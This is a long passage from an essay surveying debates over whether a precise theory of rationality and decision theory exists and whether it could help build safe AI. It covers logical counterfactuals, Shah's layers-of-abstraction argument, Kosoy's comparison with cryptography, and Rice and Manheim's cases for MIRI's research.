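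On the third view, P should use its own beliefs to judge how likely Q is to defect, given that P defects. This approach came up in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, where Demski said that almost everyone who had thought hard about the matter agreed that an agent controls the policy of agents who "sufficiently resemble" it. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, asked how he could estimate, even in principle, how many extra votes his candidate would get if he voted for her. Demski answered that it depended on how strongly his decision correlated with other people's, and on how much stronger the correlation would become if he forgot some of what he knew.

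A commenter proposed a simple case to make this exact, with ten voters and two candidates. Either every voter has a 60% chance of choosing the first candidate or every voter has a 40% chance, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The commenter didn't finish the calculation, which goes as follows. If you vote for the first candidate, the 60% world becomes 60% likely, so each of the other nine voters has a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% chance of agreeing with you. If you vote for the second, each has a 48% chance of choosing the first. Voting for the first candidate rather than the second therefore raises the number of votes you should expect the first to get from the others by 9 × 0.04 = 0.36. Demski thought that the effect would seldom change anyone's mind in real elections, because very few people are moved by such arguments.

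P's difficulty is deciding what to forget. If P knows the rating and both cut-offs, it is certain that Q will cooperate and that it will cooperate itself, so it can't assign a probability to anything "given that I defect". P gets the third row's answer only if it ignores the rating. Demski called this step "ad-hoc" and asked how much information an agent should set aside and whether realistic agents have a single set of starting probabilities to go back to. Coherence therefore narrows the possible answers but doesn't determine a single one.

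Experience may not help either. Demski described an agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. The small box holds $1, and the large box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the large box. Suppose the agent starts out believing that its choice doesn't affect the contents. If it takes only the large box, it finds $10 and concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. It never sees what would have happened if it had taken both, so nothing forces it to give up this belief. Demski regarded this as a fault and wanted stricter rules that would let the agent learn that two-boxers get $1.

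### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Taylor has argued that no full account of logical counterfactuals is possible. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she imagines a robot that learns its own source code, takes action X, and later runs the code and confirms that it outputs X. If the robot still believes it could have taken Y, it has to imagine a world in which the same code outputs Y, and reasoning about that world eventually leads to a contradiction.

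Taylor's first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can work out what would follow from each option and choose the best. Once it knows its action, every "if" statement about the other option is trivially true and no longer useful. Taylor's *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism* applies this approach to the five-and-ten problem, among other problems.

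This view makes it hard to say whether somebody else chose well, because an observer with a faster computer may already know what the robot will do and so have no other options to compare. Spurious proofs are also still a danger if the robot becomes sure of its action too early. If this view is right, a realist account of counterfactuals is impossible, but agents can still deliberate.

Her second alternative is that if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different source code. This describes a possible world, so it involves no contradiction. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that the agent's actual code takes the $5 no longer implies anything about an agent that takes the $10, because that agent would have different code.

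But a world in which the code was different may differ in other ways too. One commenter imagined an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left, which always yields 10, and going right, which yields 5. To consider going right, the agent has to imagine being a program with a built-in exception that occasionally makes it go right. If a tenth of the worlds that produce such programs are much richer than the real one, the agent may go right about one time in ten, because a lucky agent in a rich world would do that. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect optimiser choosing the worse option. The commenter found the idea more plausible after her explanation but still expected it to fail in this way, and Taylor has since written that it works less well than she thought.

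The similar-program case remains difficult for Taylor's second approach. If P had defected, its code would have been different. Whether Q's code would have been different too depends on the programs' history, for instance whether one team wrote both. An advantage is that this question has an answer people can investigate. But the approach makes P's best move depend on history that may have nothing to do with how either program now works.

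Leong doubts that people can find linked choices by looking at the world alone. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) describes the problem as working out which processes depend on which others, and Leong argues that the answer is more about what someone knows than about the world itself. Leong later argued that counterfactuals are circular because people can only understand them from a point of view that already uses them. For example, anyone who asks which definition would be most useful is already asking what would happen if people adopted it. If this is correct, nobody can define counterfactuals in terms of something more basic. There could still be facts about them, just as there could be facts about what people should do even if "should" has no simpler definition.

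In the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Scott Garrabrant said that EDT was "obviously philosophically correct" for ideal reasoners, and that causal decision theory (CDT) was uglier but better suited to agents with imperfect knowledge of themselves. He hoped that the successors to Cartesian frames and factored sets, two mathematical frameworks for describing agents and their surroundings, would remove the need to choose between EDT and CDT. A better description of agents might well show that the question rests on a mistake. But P would still have to cooperate or defect, so the new framework would need to replace the comparison that P can't make now.

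### Whether the missing solution counts against realism

By late 2026 no account of logical counterfactuals had won general acceptance. *Operationalizing FDT*, online by March 2026, was an attempt to define a logical version of CDT's causal intervention. In July 2026 *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* described the wider debate over FDT as an impasse in which neither side would give up its intuitions.

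The failures of proposed solutions are some evidence against realism. A sceptic would expect each proposal to work for the cases that inspired it and fail elsewhere, and so far that has happened. Proof search fails in the five-and-ten problem, its patched version fails for other people's programs, and conditional probability fails in the Troll Bridge problem.

The evidence isn't strong, though, because few people have worked on the problem, and hard problems can stay open for a long time. The matrix multiplication exponent was unknown for more than fifty years before OpenAI's proof of November 2026 showed that it is exactly 9/4. But mathematicians could state exactly what they were looking for, whereas nobody has an agreed test for a correct theory of logical counterfactuals beyond a handful of cases like the five-and-ten problem, where the right choice is obvious. There is no agreed answer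 in the similar-program case, where a theory would be most useful. The lack of a test should worry a realist more than the years without a solution.

Failure to find an account of logical counterfactuals also counts against FDT more than against the idea of a single correct decision theory. CDT and EDT don't need logical counterfactuals in the same way, although both have their own trouble with agents that can predict themselves. If no such account is possible, FDT can't be correct in the form that Yudkowsky and Soares gave it, but one of its rivals still could be.

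## How precise a theory of rationality must be to help build safe AI

Even if researchers found an account of logical counterfactuals, and with it a complete theory of ideal decision-making, engineers would still have to use the theory to build a safe machine. Rohin Shah doubted that they could. In 2020 he proposed replacing the question of how "real" rationality is with the more practical question of whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to build layers of abstraction on. Shah guessed that there isn't, and that Demski would guess that there is. Demski liked the new wording and agreed that this was a crux between them.

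### Layers of abstraction

People build complicated things in layers, and at each layer they ignore most of what happens below. Shah's example was adding two numbers on a computer. A programmer who writes "x + y" in the language Python can assume that the result will be the sum, without thinking about the logic gates that compute it, tiny circuits that each combine a few ones and zeros by a fixed rule. In the older language C, programmers have to remember that the machine reserves limited space for each number, because a sum too big for that space can come out wrong. Programmers call an abstraction "leaky" when it fails to hide details like this from the layers below.

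Someone working several layers up would have to remember where the abstraction at every layer fails, and team members would have to explain all of these failures to each other. Shah concluded that people can generally build on an abstraction only if its predictions are extremely precise and accurate. Logic gates meet this standard, and search engines run on them, even though it would be very hard to explain how a search engine works in terms of gates alone.

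Less precise theories support only shorter chains of reasoning. For example, evolutionary theory implies that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective. This follows almost directly, since the drug kills the susceptible bacteria and the resistant ones multiply. Shah counted conclusions like this as one level above the theory.

Issa Rice's notes in *Something like realism about rationality* divide Shah's case into three premises:

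1. It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real AGI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of embedded rationality, the kind MIRI works on.
3. Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

If all three premises are true, such theories are unlikely to be much help to anyone building AGI. Shah held the premises with weak confidence. The levels he meant in the second premise were the step from MIRI's theory to machine learning and the step from machine learning to AGI. He granted that these weren't exactly layers of abstraction but thought the same principle applied. He didn't demand as much of all safety research. Conceptual work on the safety of machine learning is also imprecise, but it is directly about the systems people are building, so it only has to support one level.

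Issa Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, defined a precise theory as one that can scale to two or more levels, and an imprecise theory as one that can scale to at most one. This makes the first premise true by definition. Shah's own standard concerns the accuracy of a theory's predictions, so it leaves open whether an imprecise theory could still scale to two or more levels.

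### Companies, governments and faulty transistors

Daniel Filan thought that an imprecise theory might still help people build things. Business schools teach theories of management that are nothing like physics, yet some are better than others, and Filan cited a study in which management advice raised the productivity of companies in developing countries. The founders of the United States also argued at length about how a state could secure individual liberty, and designed a government based on those arguments. Filan acknowledged that the government does not protect liberty very reliably, and that both theories had relied on a good deal of experiment. He didn't think that systems built on such theories were reliable enough to meet the standards of a computer security expert.

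Shah replied that a company organised on a theory of management is only one level above the theory, and that the American government, if Filan was right about it, was a particularly impressive example of the same thing. The number of levels depends on how one counts. A constitution supports a legal system, which supports the contracts that companies rely on, so a company could be several levels above liberalism. But nobody derives company law from liberal philosophy. Lawmakers and managers correct each layer as problems appear, so the layers may depend more on experience than on the theory. Builders of AI can make corrections in the same way as long as their early mistakes are survivable. Shah accepted that relying on experience would look worse if people had to get everything right before a sudden jump in AI's abilities, though he still wouldn't have been convinced that MIRI's strategy was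 the right one.

Filan also argued that higher layers can tolerate errors in the layers below them. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for failures. Suppose that a machine needs 1,000 parts to work, and each works 99.9% of the time. The machine works only 37% of the time. If the designer installs three copies of each part and uses the majority output, that output is wrong only about three times in a million, and the whole machine works 99.7% of the time.

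This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Filan made a similar assumption when he said that economists can model a market fairly well even if individual buyers are sometimes irrational, provided that their lapses are uncorrelated. But a mistake in a theory of rationality would probably affect every part that engineers designed with it, so extra copies wouldn't protect against it. The designer also has to know roughly how often the parts fail. Shah agreed that a theory with error bars would be easier to build on, but he would have been surprised if a mathematical theory of embedded rationality came with error bars narrow enough to be useful. As far as he knew, deep learning theorists could tightly bound a network's error on new examples only in special cases, which didn't include the field's main successes.

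David Manheim, who later worked with Rice on a paper about the debate, thought that error bars were the central issue. Every move to a higher level of description loses some accuracy, even in physics. Physicists can use Newton's theory instead of quantum theory because they know how much accuracy they lose. Economists often do better with a model of perfectly rational agents than with more realistic psychology, because they know the simple model is wrong and can begin to say by how much. With the realistic models, nobody can work out how the errors add up across an economy.

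Manheim's version improves on Shah's because it explains why people can build on some theories that are plainly false. But it does little to support MIRI's theories. Logical induction, one of the most developed of them, puts no limit on how long a reasoner's probabilities take to become accurate, so an engineer can't use it to calculate a margin of error for a machine that has to work on a particular date.

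### Security arguments with few assumptions

Demski questioned whether high confidence has to come from accurate prediction. In computer security, a good argument that a system is safe rests on a few assumptions, each very likely, and doesn't usually include an exact model of the attackers. A system that depends on such a model is probably less secure. If three assumptions are each 99% likely, the chance that all three are true is at least 97%. With thirty, it could be as low as 70%.

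Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. If the theory is imprecise and the system is a level or more above it, engineers will find it hard to state the assumptions and nearly impossible to be very confident in them. One such assumption might be "this network reasons approximately like a logical inductor", but it isn't clear what "approximately" should mean or how anyone would check.

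*Safety Cases* (2024) lists sixteen arguments that a developer could use to justify the safety of an AI system, and rates each on whether developers could make it soon, how much confidence it could give, and how well it would extend to very powerful systems. The three rated highest overall rely on monitoring the system, having it reason in a form people can inspect, and using testbeds. These are arguments about real systems, the kind Shah wanted, and developers can make them without a general theory of rationality. But none of the sixteen gets full marks on all three criteria, and according to the paper, strong arguments about very powerful systems will probably require research advances. Demski could reasonably hope that theory will supply some of those advances.

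### Kosoy's comparison with cryptography

Filan rejected the third premise as a claim about mathematical theories of embedded rationality in general, largely for Kosoy's reasons. Kosoy argued that a simple theory of rationality should exist and gave a precedent for how such a theory could make machines safer.

People have used codes since ancient times, but in the 1930s there was next to no theory of them. Claude Shannon later developed one that ignored limits on computing power. Kosoy imagined someone in the 1960s calling cryptography an obviously messy subject in which theory was next to useless. Modern cryptographers prove that an attacker with realistic computing power can't break a protocol if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. They generally can't prove that the problems are hard, but many protocols depend on a small number of connected conjectures. Researchers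 can therefore concentrate on testing those, and evidence for one raises confidence in every protocol that relies on it.

This is a good reply to the demand for extreme precision, because the foundations are uncertain but the steps built on them are exact. Engineers who use such a protocol know which uncertain assumptions they rely on. As Kosoy acknowledged, they still have to make sure that the theory's assumptions hold for the real machine. The larger difference is that cryptographers can define what it means to break a code, while there is no agreed mathematical definition of a safe AI system. Kosoy thought that finding one was among the main benefits a theory could bring.

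Kosoy also argued that the cause of a danger determines which theory engineers need. They need mechanics to keep an aircraft from breaking apart and chemistry to keep its fuel from exploding. Testing alone isn't enough when failures are rare. A car that explodes once in 100,000 trips has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 test drives without exploding.

Kosoy traced the danger from AI to Goodhart's curse, the tendency of a system that searches for the highest score on an imperfect measure to find options that the measure overrates. Suppose every option is worth 50 points, but the measure is wrong by anything from −10 to +10, all equally likely. The higher-scoring of two options is overrated by 3.3 points on average, and the highest-scoring of a hundred by 9.8. More searching makes the problem worse on any kind of machine. Kosoy concluded that AI safety requires the most general theory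 of intelligence, as well as messier, higher-level knowledge.

The curse is general, but the protection against it might not be. In the example, the damage depends on how wrong the measure is and how many options the system can reach. For a real AI system, both depend on its training and surroundings. Engineers could learn from a general theory to look for these two factors without learning what they are for a particular system.

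In a comment on Rice's post, Kosoy described three plans, from the strongest guarantees to the weakest:

- **Plan A:** a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and either a proof that the algorithm is aligned or evidence as good as cryptographers have.
- **Plan B:** a definition, a proof for an impractical algorithm, and informal arguments and experiments suggesting that a practical one is just as well aligned.
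- **Plan C:** rigorous models of every way that alignment could fail, with theory-inspired arguments that a particular algorithm avoids them all.

Plan B has a precedent in Q-learning, a method for learning from rewards. The basic method comes with a proof that it will eventually find the best behaviour. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, had no such proof, but its designers modelled it on the basic method.

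Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about MIRI's work, because each plan is directly about the AI system that people will eventually build. He thought MIRI's work would help only if a better understanding of reasoning later helped someone carry out one of the plans. Kosoy saw a closer connection between MIRI's work and the plans, and thought, for example, that an AI would need counterfactuals to translate its user's knowledge into its own terms.

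### Building an agent and predicting one

Demski pointed out that an exact understanding of agents could mean either knowing enough to build a rational agent from the ground up or being able to look at an agent and predict roughly what it will do before running it. He believed that people would eventually manage the first. He expected theories of the second kind to be much more approximate, because nobody can be sure exactly what a learning system will learn in a complicated world.

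Rice and Manheim (2022) write in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* that a builder needs at least one advanced AI system that people understand well, while a predictor who wants to deal with whatever others build needs to understand all advanced AI systems, including those whose workings are obscure.

Kosoy thought the second aim was too ambitious, citing a result in computer science called Rice's theorem (named after a different Rice). Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it would ever do some forbidden thing. If we took a program that never does the forbidden thing and added an instruction to do it at the end, the new program would do it if and only if the original program finishes. The checker could therefore tell which programs finish, and Turing's result on the halting problem rules that out. A builder can avoid the problem by choosing a program simple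 enough to prove things about.

The theorem doesn't rule out approximate predictions, or exact ones for agents of a restricted design. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher working towards a predictive theory, compared it to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate everything about a gas from the laws governing its particles, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest. Bensinger doubted that anyone could have a theory of arbitrary agents during the critical period when AGI is new.

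The distinction also exposes a gap in Shah's three premises. Rice's notes suggest a fourth, that even a precise theory is hard to apply to AI systems that nobody built using it. If so, Shah's conclusion could hold even if the third premise is false. Researchers might discover exactly how to build a rational agent from scratch while companies kept training systems that the theory didn't describe. When Shah considered the possibility of building aligned AGI without machine learning, he asked when the theory would start to account for computational complexity.

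### Liberalism and population genetics

Filan later thought much of the argument between himself, Shah and Demski had come from different ideas of what denying realism meant. Shah took it to mean that a theory of rationality would be about as real as the theory of liberalism, while Demski took it to mean that such a theory would be about as real as population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited traits spread. Filan leaned towards Shah's reading, but also thought "realism" referred to something more like a mood than a proposition.

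The difference matters because population genetics is precise in a way that liberalism isn't. One of its basic results is the Price equation. If descendants inherit a trait exactly, the change in the trait's average value *z* over a generation is

Δz = Cov(w, z) / W

where *w* is an individual's number of descendants, *W* is the average of *w*, and Cov measures how far *w* and the trait go together. Suppose that half of a population of bacteria are resistant to an antibiotic and leave three descendants each, while the others leave one. Count resistance as 1 and its absence as 0. The covariance is 0.5 and *W* is 2, so the resistant share rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%. The reasons why the resistant bacteria leave three descendants may be hopelessly complicated, but anyone who can count descendants can use the equation.

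Demski could therefore compare rationality to fitness and still expect a theory that others could build on, as biologists built on fitness to develop the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Shah admitted that he had been ignoring this sort of theory, and accepted that an abstraction can have a complicated input if people can estimate that input well in practice. So he and Demski could agree with Ngo's original comparison and disagree about what followed from it, which helps explain why Demski kept denying that it was a crux.

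Demski also doubted that you can tell much about a theory's usefulness from its precision. Astronomy is very precise but has few industrial applications, while medicine is imprecise but affects everybody. He suggested that people would care a great deal about the theory of fitness if they were sending ships to seed other planets with life. For AI, he thought the question was whether a theory of rationality is the kind that applies to building intelligent machines.

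### Trained networks

The strongest AI systems are now neural networks, which developers trained without a complete theory of rationality. This supports Shah's assumption that such a theory could make a difference only through machine learning. Judging by the experiments on language models' preferences described earlier, expected utility theory describes these networks about as well as it describes shoppers. It predicts their broad preferences, but there are too many exceptions to support guarantees about their behavior. This is roughly what one would expect from Shah's argument.

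Some theorists don't think today's models are the right test. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, wrote that it was hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to the work, since the powerful agents it concerns don't exist yet. An anonymous critic replied that humans and current AI models are both somewhat intelligent and somewhat agentic, and that models are cheap to experiment on. If a theory of agency couldn't explain anything about either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI systems, which would probably be just as messy. Another commenter, aysja, answered that many fundamental ideas came from thinking rather than experiments, including Turing machines and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The critic responded that such theories succeeded only because scientists then tested them and threw out the ones that failed.

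The critic's argument is stronger where safety is concerned. A claim that a particular network will behave safely is a claim about the world, so it needs empirical testing, unlike Turing's proof that some problems are uncomputable. Altair in fact told another commenter that the aim was a theory that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The commenter asked for examples, and took the continued lack of them as a reason to doubt that the idealised models were relevant.

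Even if a precise theory exists, it may not be found in time to help. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reports that MIRI itself had moved away from agent foundations because it had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough. Some researchers are still looking for a precise theory. LessWrong's *agent foundations* page lists October 2025 lectures by Kosoy on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers, and an April 2026 paper on predicting sequences.

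Theory can also guide the design of a new system instead of explaining an existing one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One component generates causal theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Ideally, both are Bayesian, so probability theory defines what the system should compute. The design also separates the truth of a statement from the fact that somebody said it, since people can lie or be mistaken.

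This approach resembles Kosoy's Plan B, in which an exact ideal guides a practical system. It gives probability theory a more direct role in safety than any decision theory, because the system is meant to answer questions rather than choose actions. But no computer can do exact Bayesian reasoning about the whole world, so a working version would have to approximate the ideal, and its builders would need to know how far its answers fall short and on which questions.

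## How the dispute shaped judgments of decision theory's importance for alignment

Scientist AI borrows an ideal that mathematicians worked out long ago. MIRI, by contrast, wanted researchers to spend years looking for a theory that nobody had yet, rather than work directly on the machine-learning systems companies were building. To decide whether this search was worthwhile, people had to judge whether such a theory existed, whether anyone could use it, and whether there was time to find it. Realism about rationality bears mainly on whether the theory exists.

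### MIRI's case for the research

Bensinger denied that the aim was to make AI systems "decision-theoretic" and compared decision theory research to probability theory. An AGI presumably won't look like a probability textbook, but its developers will still be building something that reasons about probabilities, and if they understand such reasoning, they can rely less on brute force and trial and error. He thought the same was true of counterfactuals. An AGI has to consider what would happen if it acted differently, and developers who don't understand how that works will largely be guessing when they design, inspect or repair it.

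Bensinger also quoted a more technical statement of the motive. In it, *f* is the function that takes an AI system's next action and returns how good the universe will be if the system takes that action. The whole problem of AI is then to find an action that makes *f* large. Nobody can compute *f* exactly, so the system needs a theory of logical uncertainty to estimate it. It also needs a decision theory, because "if the system takes that action" can be read in several ways, which give different versions of *f* in cases like Newcomb's problem.

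This version comes closer than Bensinger's own to assuming that one decision theory is correct, because it involves picking the "right version" of the function. Someone could want to understand counterfactuals better without expecting to find a single right version.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the FDT paper, expected the research to help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure, such as deception and unstable goals, and perhaps with some that nobody had foreseen. That may be true, but it is hard to check, because if a theory is supposed to help a little with everything, no particular failure or success counts for much as evidence.

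### Dewey's doubts

Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, published a critique of the programme in 2017, a year before Ngo's essay. Rice and Manheim quote two of his reasons. The first is that AIXI and Solomonoff induction are very close to the kind of theory MIRI was looking for but don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. The second is that the axiomatic descriptions MIRI might produce could well be "too taxing to be usefully applied to any practical AI system".

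Dewey could hold both views and still be a realist in Ngo's original sense. AIXI is already precise, and he complained that engineers can't do much with it.

Yudkowsky had given a partial answer in 2016, which Issa Rice quotes. He predicted that the techniques people could adapt for a safe AI would have very simple cores, which might take three paragraphs to explain, and that the complicated parts of the theory wouldn't carry over. His example was causal models, whose basic concept is simple even though Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory, proved many difficult things about it. If Yudkowsky was right, it matters less that the full theory takes too much computation to run. But he was describing what a successful theory would look like, which doesn't give Dewey the reason he wanted for expecting one.

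Shah similarly said that two of MIRI's newer theories, updateless decision theory and logical induction, had little to do with understanding AlphaGo, which plays Go, or OpenAI Five, which plays a video game. Filan replied that causal decision theory, game theory and probability theory had a lot to do with how people build such systems. He thought the question was whether the study of embedded agents could become as successful and influential as those older theories.

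Shah accepted that this was possible, but said it would surprise him if powerful AI was coming soon. He added that if nobody could build powerful AI without agent foundations, little would be lost by postponing the work. The worrying case was that companies could build powerful AI without the theory and cause a catastrophe. Researchers would then have to finish the theory before the companies built the AI.

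### Rice's three cases

By 2020, the argument had become hard to follow because people defended the research for different reasons and critics didn't always attack the reason its defenders had in mind. Rice tried to sort out the disagreement over the strong claim that MIRI's kind of research was the overwhelming priority in technical alignment work, and set aside the weaker claim that it was interesting and added some value.

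Rice described three possible cases for the strong claim. The names in this table come from the later paper with Manheim:

| Case | What the research has to provide | What critics reject | Does it need simple laws of rationality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, even without an exact theory | That an imprecise theory would be enough to help | No |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | That such a theory exists, or that people could use it for alignment | Yes |
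| Prediction | A theory that can take any agent and roughly predict what it will do | That such a theory exists | Yes, and they must cover agents that nobody designed using them |

None of the three needs a uniquely correct decision theory. If engineers could build a safe agent from an exact version of CDT, they wouldn't have to know whether FDT was the true account of rational choice.

Bensinger replied that the deconfusion and precise specification cases both sounded roughly right. He said that people can use mathematics to understand reasoning better, which will probably also improve their informal descriptions of it, and that they may find they had been using the wrong high-level concepts. He had not checked this description with MIRI's researchers, who had different ideas about how people were most likely to achieve aligned AGI.

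Although Ngo had started the debate, he replied that he was "very excited" about deconfusion and expected it to lead to imprecise theories of rationality and intelligence. He objected to looking for an imprecise theory through precise technical research, and wanted the work to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. He also admitted that some of his earlier criticisms had missed what mattered to the researchers. He said this was partly because nobody had clearly laid out the position, so critics had to work out what it was before arguing against it.

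Shah doubted that anyone could build several levels on an imprecise theory, but he made an exception for confusions about AGI itself. One of MIRI's examples was the remark that people could always just unplug a dangerous AI, and Shah thought it was important and great that the confusion behind it had been cleared up.

Rice combined the cases into a single logical statement that MIRI's research is the top priority if work on machine-learning safety is unpromising and at least one of the three cases succeeds. A rough example shows how much realism matters. It leaves out the prediction case and treats the chances as independent. Someone might give a 20% chance that an imprecise theory would be enough, and a 30% chance that people could use a precise theory if they had one. If she is sure that no precise theory can be found, the research has a 20% chance of being what alignment needs. If she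 is sure that one can, the chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%. If she also gives machine-learning safety a 50% chance of being unpromising, the two figures fall to 10% and 22%. With these made-up numbers, going from complete scepticism to complete realism roughly doubles her estimate but leaves it well under a half.

### What Rice and Manheim added

The 2022 paper includes a fourth case, incidental utility, which is the weaker claim that Rice had set aside. The claim is that the research does some good for AI safety. This is much easier to defend, but it doesn't help a funder choose between projects because it doesn't compare the research with anything else.

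Rice and Manheim also cover objections that don't depend on what kind of theory the research produces. Other work, such as work on machine-learning safety and cognitive psychology, might reduce the same confusion. The research might even be harmful if it helped people build powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. Wei Dai had given this as a personal reason for stopping work on decision theory. This objection is awkward for a realist, because a precise theory of intelligence that is useful enough to make AI safe would probably also help make it more capable. Demski accepted in 2020 that the same knowledge could speed up progress on both safety and capabilities.

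They could find no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction case, although some critics, possibly including Dewey, seemed to attribute it to MIRI. Some of the criticism may therefore have been aimed at a position that MIRI's researchers didn't hold. John Wentworth, who didn't work at MIRI, did accept the prediction case. He expected the problem of analysing arbitrary agents to be directly solvable, and thought this was a sufficient but not necessary reason to make the research the top priority.

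According to Rice and Manheim, most people in these discussions agreed that the field should support several approaches at once. People who disagreed about realism could therefore agree that some of this research should continue, and argue only about how much.

### Who treated realism as a crux

One commenter on Ngo's essay asked how many people thought realism was their own crux and how many only thought it was somebody else's. The distinction was useful because many readers thought the essay had identified the main point of disagreement. Demski thought that people who considered realism their crux were probably mistaken, and that the essay might have made the discussion worse.

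Among realists, Filan came closest to treating realism as a crux. In a comment he later withdrew, he said he expected there to be a theory of bounded rationality about as neat as electromagnetism. If he became convinced that there was no such theory, he would be less interested in AIXI and learning theory and more interested in experiments on deep learning. He didn't work at MIRI or on agent foundations, so he was not an example of a MIRI researcher whose work depended on realism.

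Shah said that if he believed in realism about rationality, he would be closer to accepting MIRI's account of how its work would help. He couldn't say whether he would actually change his mind without knowing exactly what he had come to believe. He broke that account into three claims:

1. People can learn more than they already know about the rationality of ideal agents.
2. This will let them build AI systems that they understand better than today's.
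3. They can do it in time to affect real AI systems.

Shah agreed with the first claim, somewhat agreed with the second, and rejected the third. Demski was also pessimistic about the third, but he had so little hope of making AI safe without this understanding that he worked as though there would be time. He thought he was better suited to contributing in that case. In 2018 he had written that safety work "seems fairly hopeless" while people were so confused about rationality and agency, even though he doubted that a true decision theory existed.

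Demski first guessed that they disagreed mainly about the third claim and about how hopeless the usual approaches were. Shah thought they disagreed mainly about the second claim. He doubted that any theory of rationality would be precise enough to build on, and Demski agreed that this was a crux. So they were divided by a question close to realism, though Demski had denied that realism was his crux. They also differed on how badly things would go without the theory, which can greatly affect whether it seems worth pursuing. A slow theoretical project with a 2% chance of success looks like a poor use of a researcher's time if ordinary machine-learning research has a 50% chance of producing safe AI, but quite a good one if that chance is 1%.

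Paul Christiano's doubts were closer to Ngo's original ones. Jessica Taylor's summary of his views includes the intuition that there is reason to expect the details of good reasoning to be "messy". Rice and Manheim read this as a rejection of the precise theory itself. Shah's doubts went further. When somebody suggested that an ideal reasoner might be like a Carnot engine, an idealised engine that sets a limit on the efficiency of real ones, he was unsure whether such a reasoner existed. Even if it did, he thought people were unlikely to identify it, understand it deeply and use it to improve machine learning before someone built powerful AI by other means.

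### Garfinkel's estimate

Garfinkel's objection would apply even if a precise theory arrived in time. He made it in the comments on the 2019 question-and-answer thread *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, where he estimated a less than 10% chance that research on normative decision theory would help to avoid large accidental harm from AI.

His reason was the gap between "is" and "ought". A normative decision theory says what an agent ought to do, whereas a safety researcher needs to know what an AI system will do and what would happen if its designers changed it. If everyone learned that CDT is the true standard of rational choice, they would know that a robot makes a mistake when it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but not which training methods produce such robots or whether they are dangerous.

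Bensinger answered that MIRI's main worry had never been that people would build CDT into an AI because they thought it was correct. MIRI was fine with good reasoning arising in an AI without anyone planning it, as long as the system was safe and its important properties weren't hidden. Its concern was that CDT and EDT both recommend strange and inconsistent behaviour. Bensinger thought this suggested that people were missing something basic about how decision-making works, and that finding it would help explain how optimisation works in general. He also denied that what makes a decision good inside an AI is a very different question from what makes one good inside a brain.

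How much realism supports research on decision theory for alignment depends on what "correct" means. If the correct theory is the one that helps agents get what they value, as Bensinger was inclined to think, then identifying it involves learning how different kinds of agent perform, which is useful to someone designing an AI. But if correctness depends on irreducible normative facts about what agents ought to do, as in the realism Garfinkel had in mind, learning those facts would not improve an engineer's predictions, so normative realism is the version that supports the research least.

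Another reply to Garfinkel's objection is that researchers might learn something useful while trying to answer a normative question, even if the answer doesn't help them. Work on logical counterfactuals is a plausible example, because an AI that reasons about its own program faces the five-and-ten problem whether or not anyone has settled what rational agents ought to do.

### Whether an AI could correct its own decision theory

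If there is one correct decision theory, and every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover it, people could perhaps leave finding it to the AI. In a 2018 Facebook discussion, Michael Cohen said he was more than 99% sure that things would go well if people built an aligned superintelligence that followed causal decision theory (CDT). He said it might not follow CDT for long, but he would trust whatever it turned itself into.

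Yudkowsky disagreed because he thought decision theory had more than one stable end point. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself becomes what he called "Son-of-CDT" rather than an FDT agent, and it still cares only about what its choice of program will physically cause.

He illustrated the danger with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a way to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the second player follows something like FDT and predictably refuses any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent making the proposal treats this policy as a fact about the world and offers $9.99, because one cent is better than nothing. It might consider building a successor that offers less, but it predicts that the other player will refuse the successor's lower offers too. It sees no way for its choice of successor to cause the other player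 to behave differently, so the successor has the same weakness.

Cohen had two replies. The FDT-like player would need to decide which agents count as descendants of a CDT agent, and he doubted that it could do so sensibly. He also argued that the first superintelligence can secure a good future only if it can prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, in which case it will never meet the player that would exploit it. The second reply is strong if a single AI gets far ahead of all the others, but much weaker if several companies build comparable systems at about the same time.

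Yudkowsky granted that CDT might be good enough for a first AGI with a limited task, provided that the AGI thought only about a narrow range of things and couldn't freely rewrite itself. But he thought its builders should still understand the more advanced theory, so that they knew which restrictions the AGI needed. He compared them to programmers choosing a sorting algorithm. He would trust a programmer who understood the more sophisticated algorithm and chose a simpler one because it was easier to debug, but not one who chose the simpler algorithm because it was the best they could understand.

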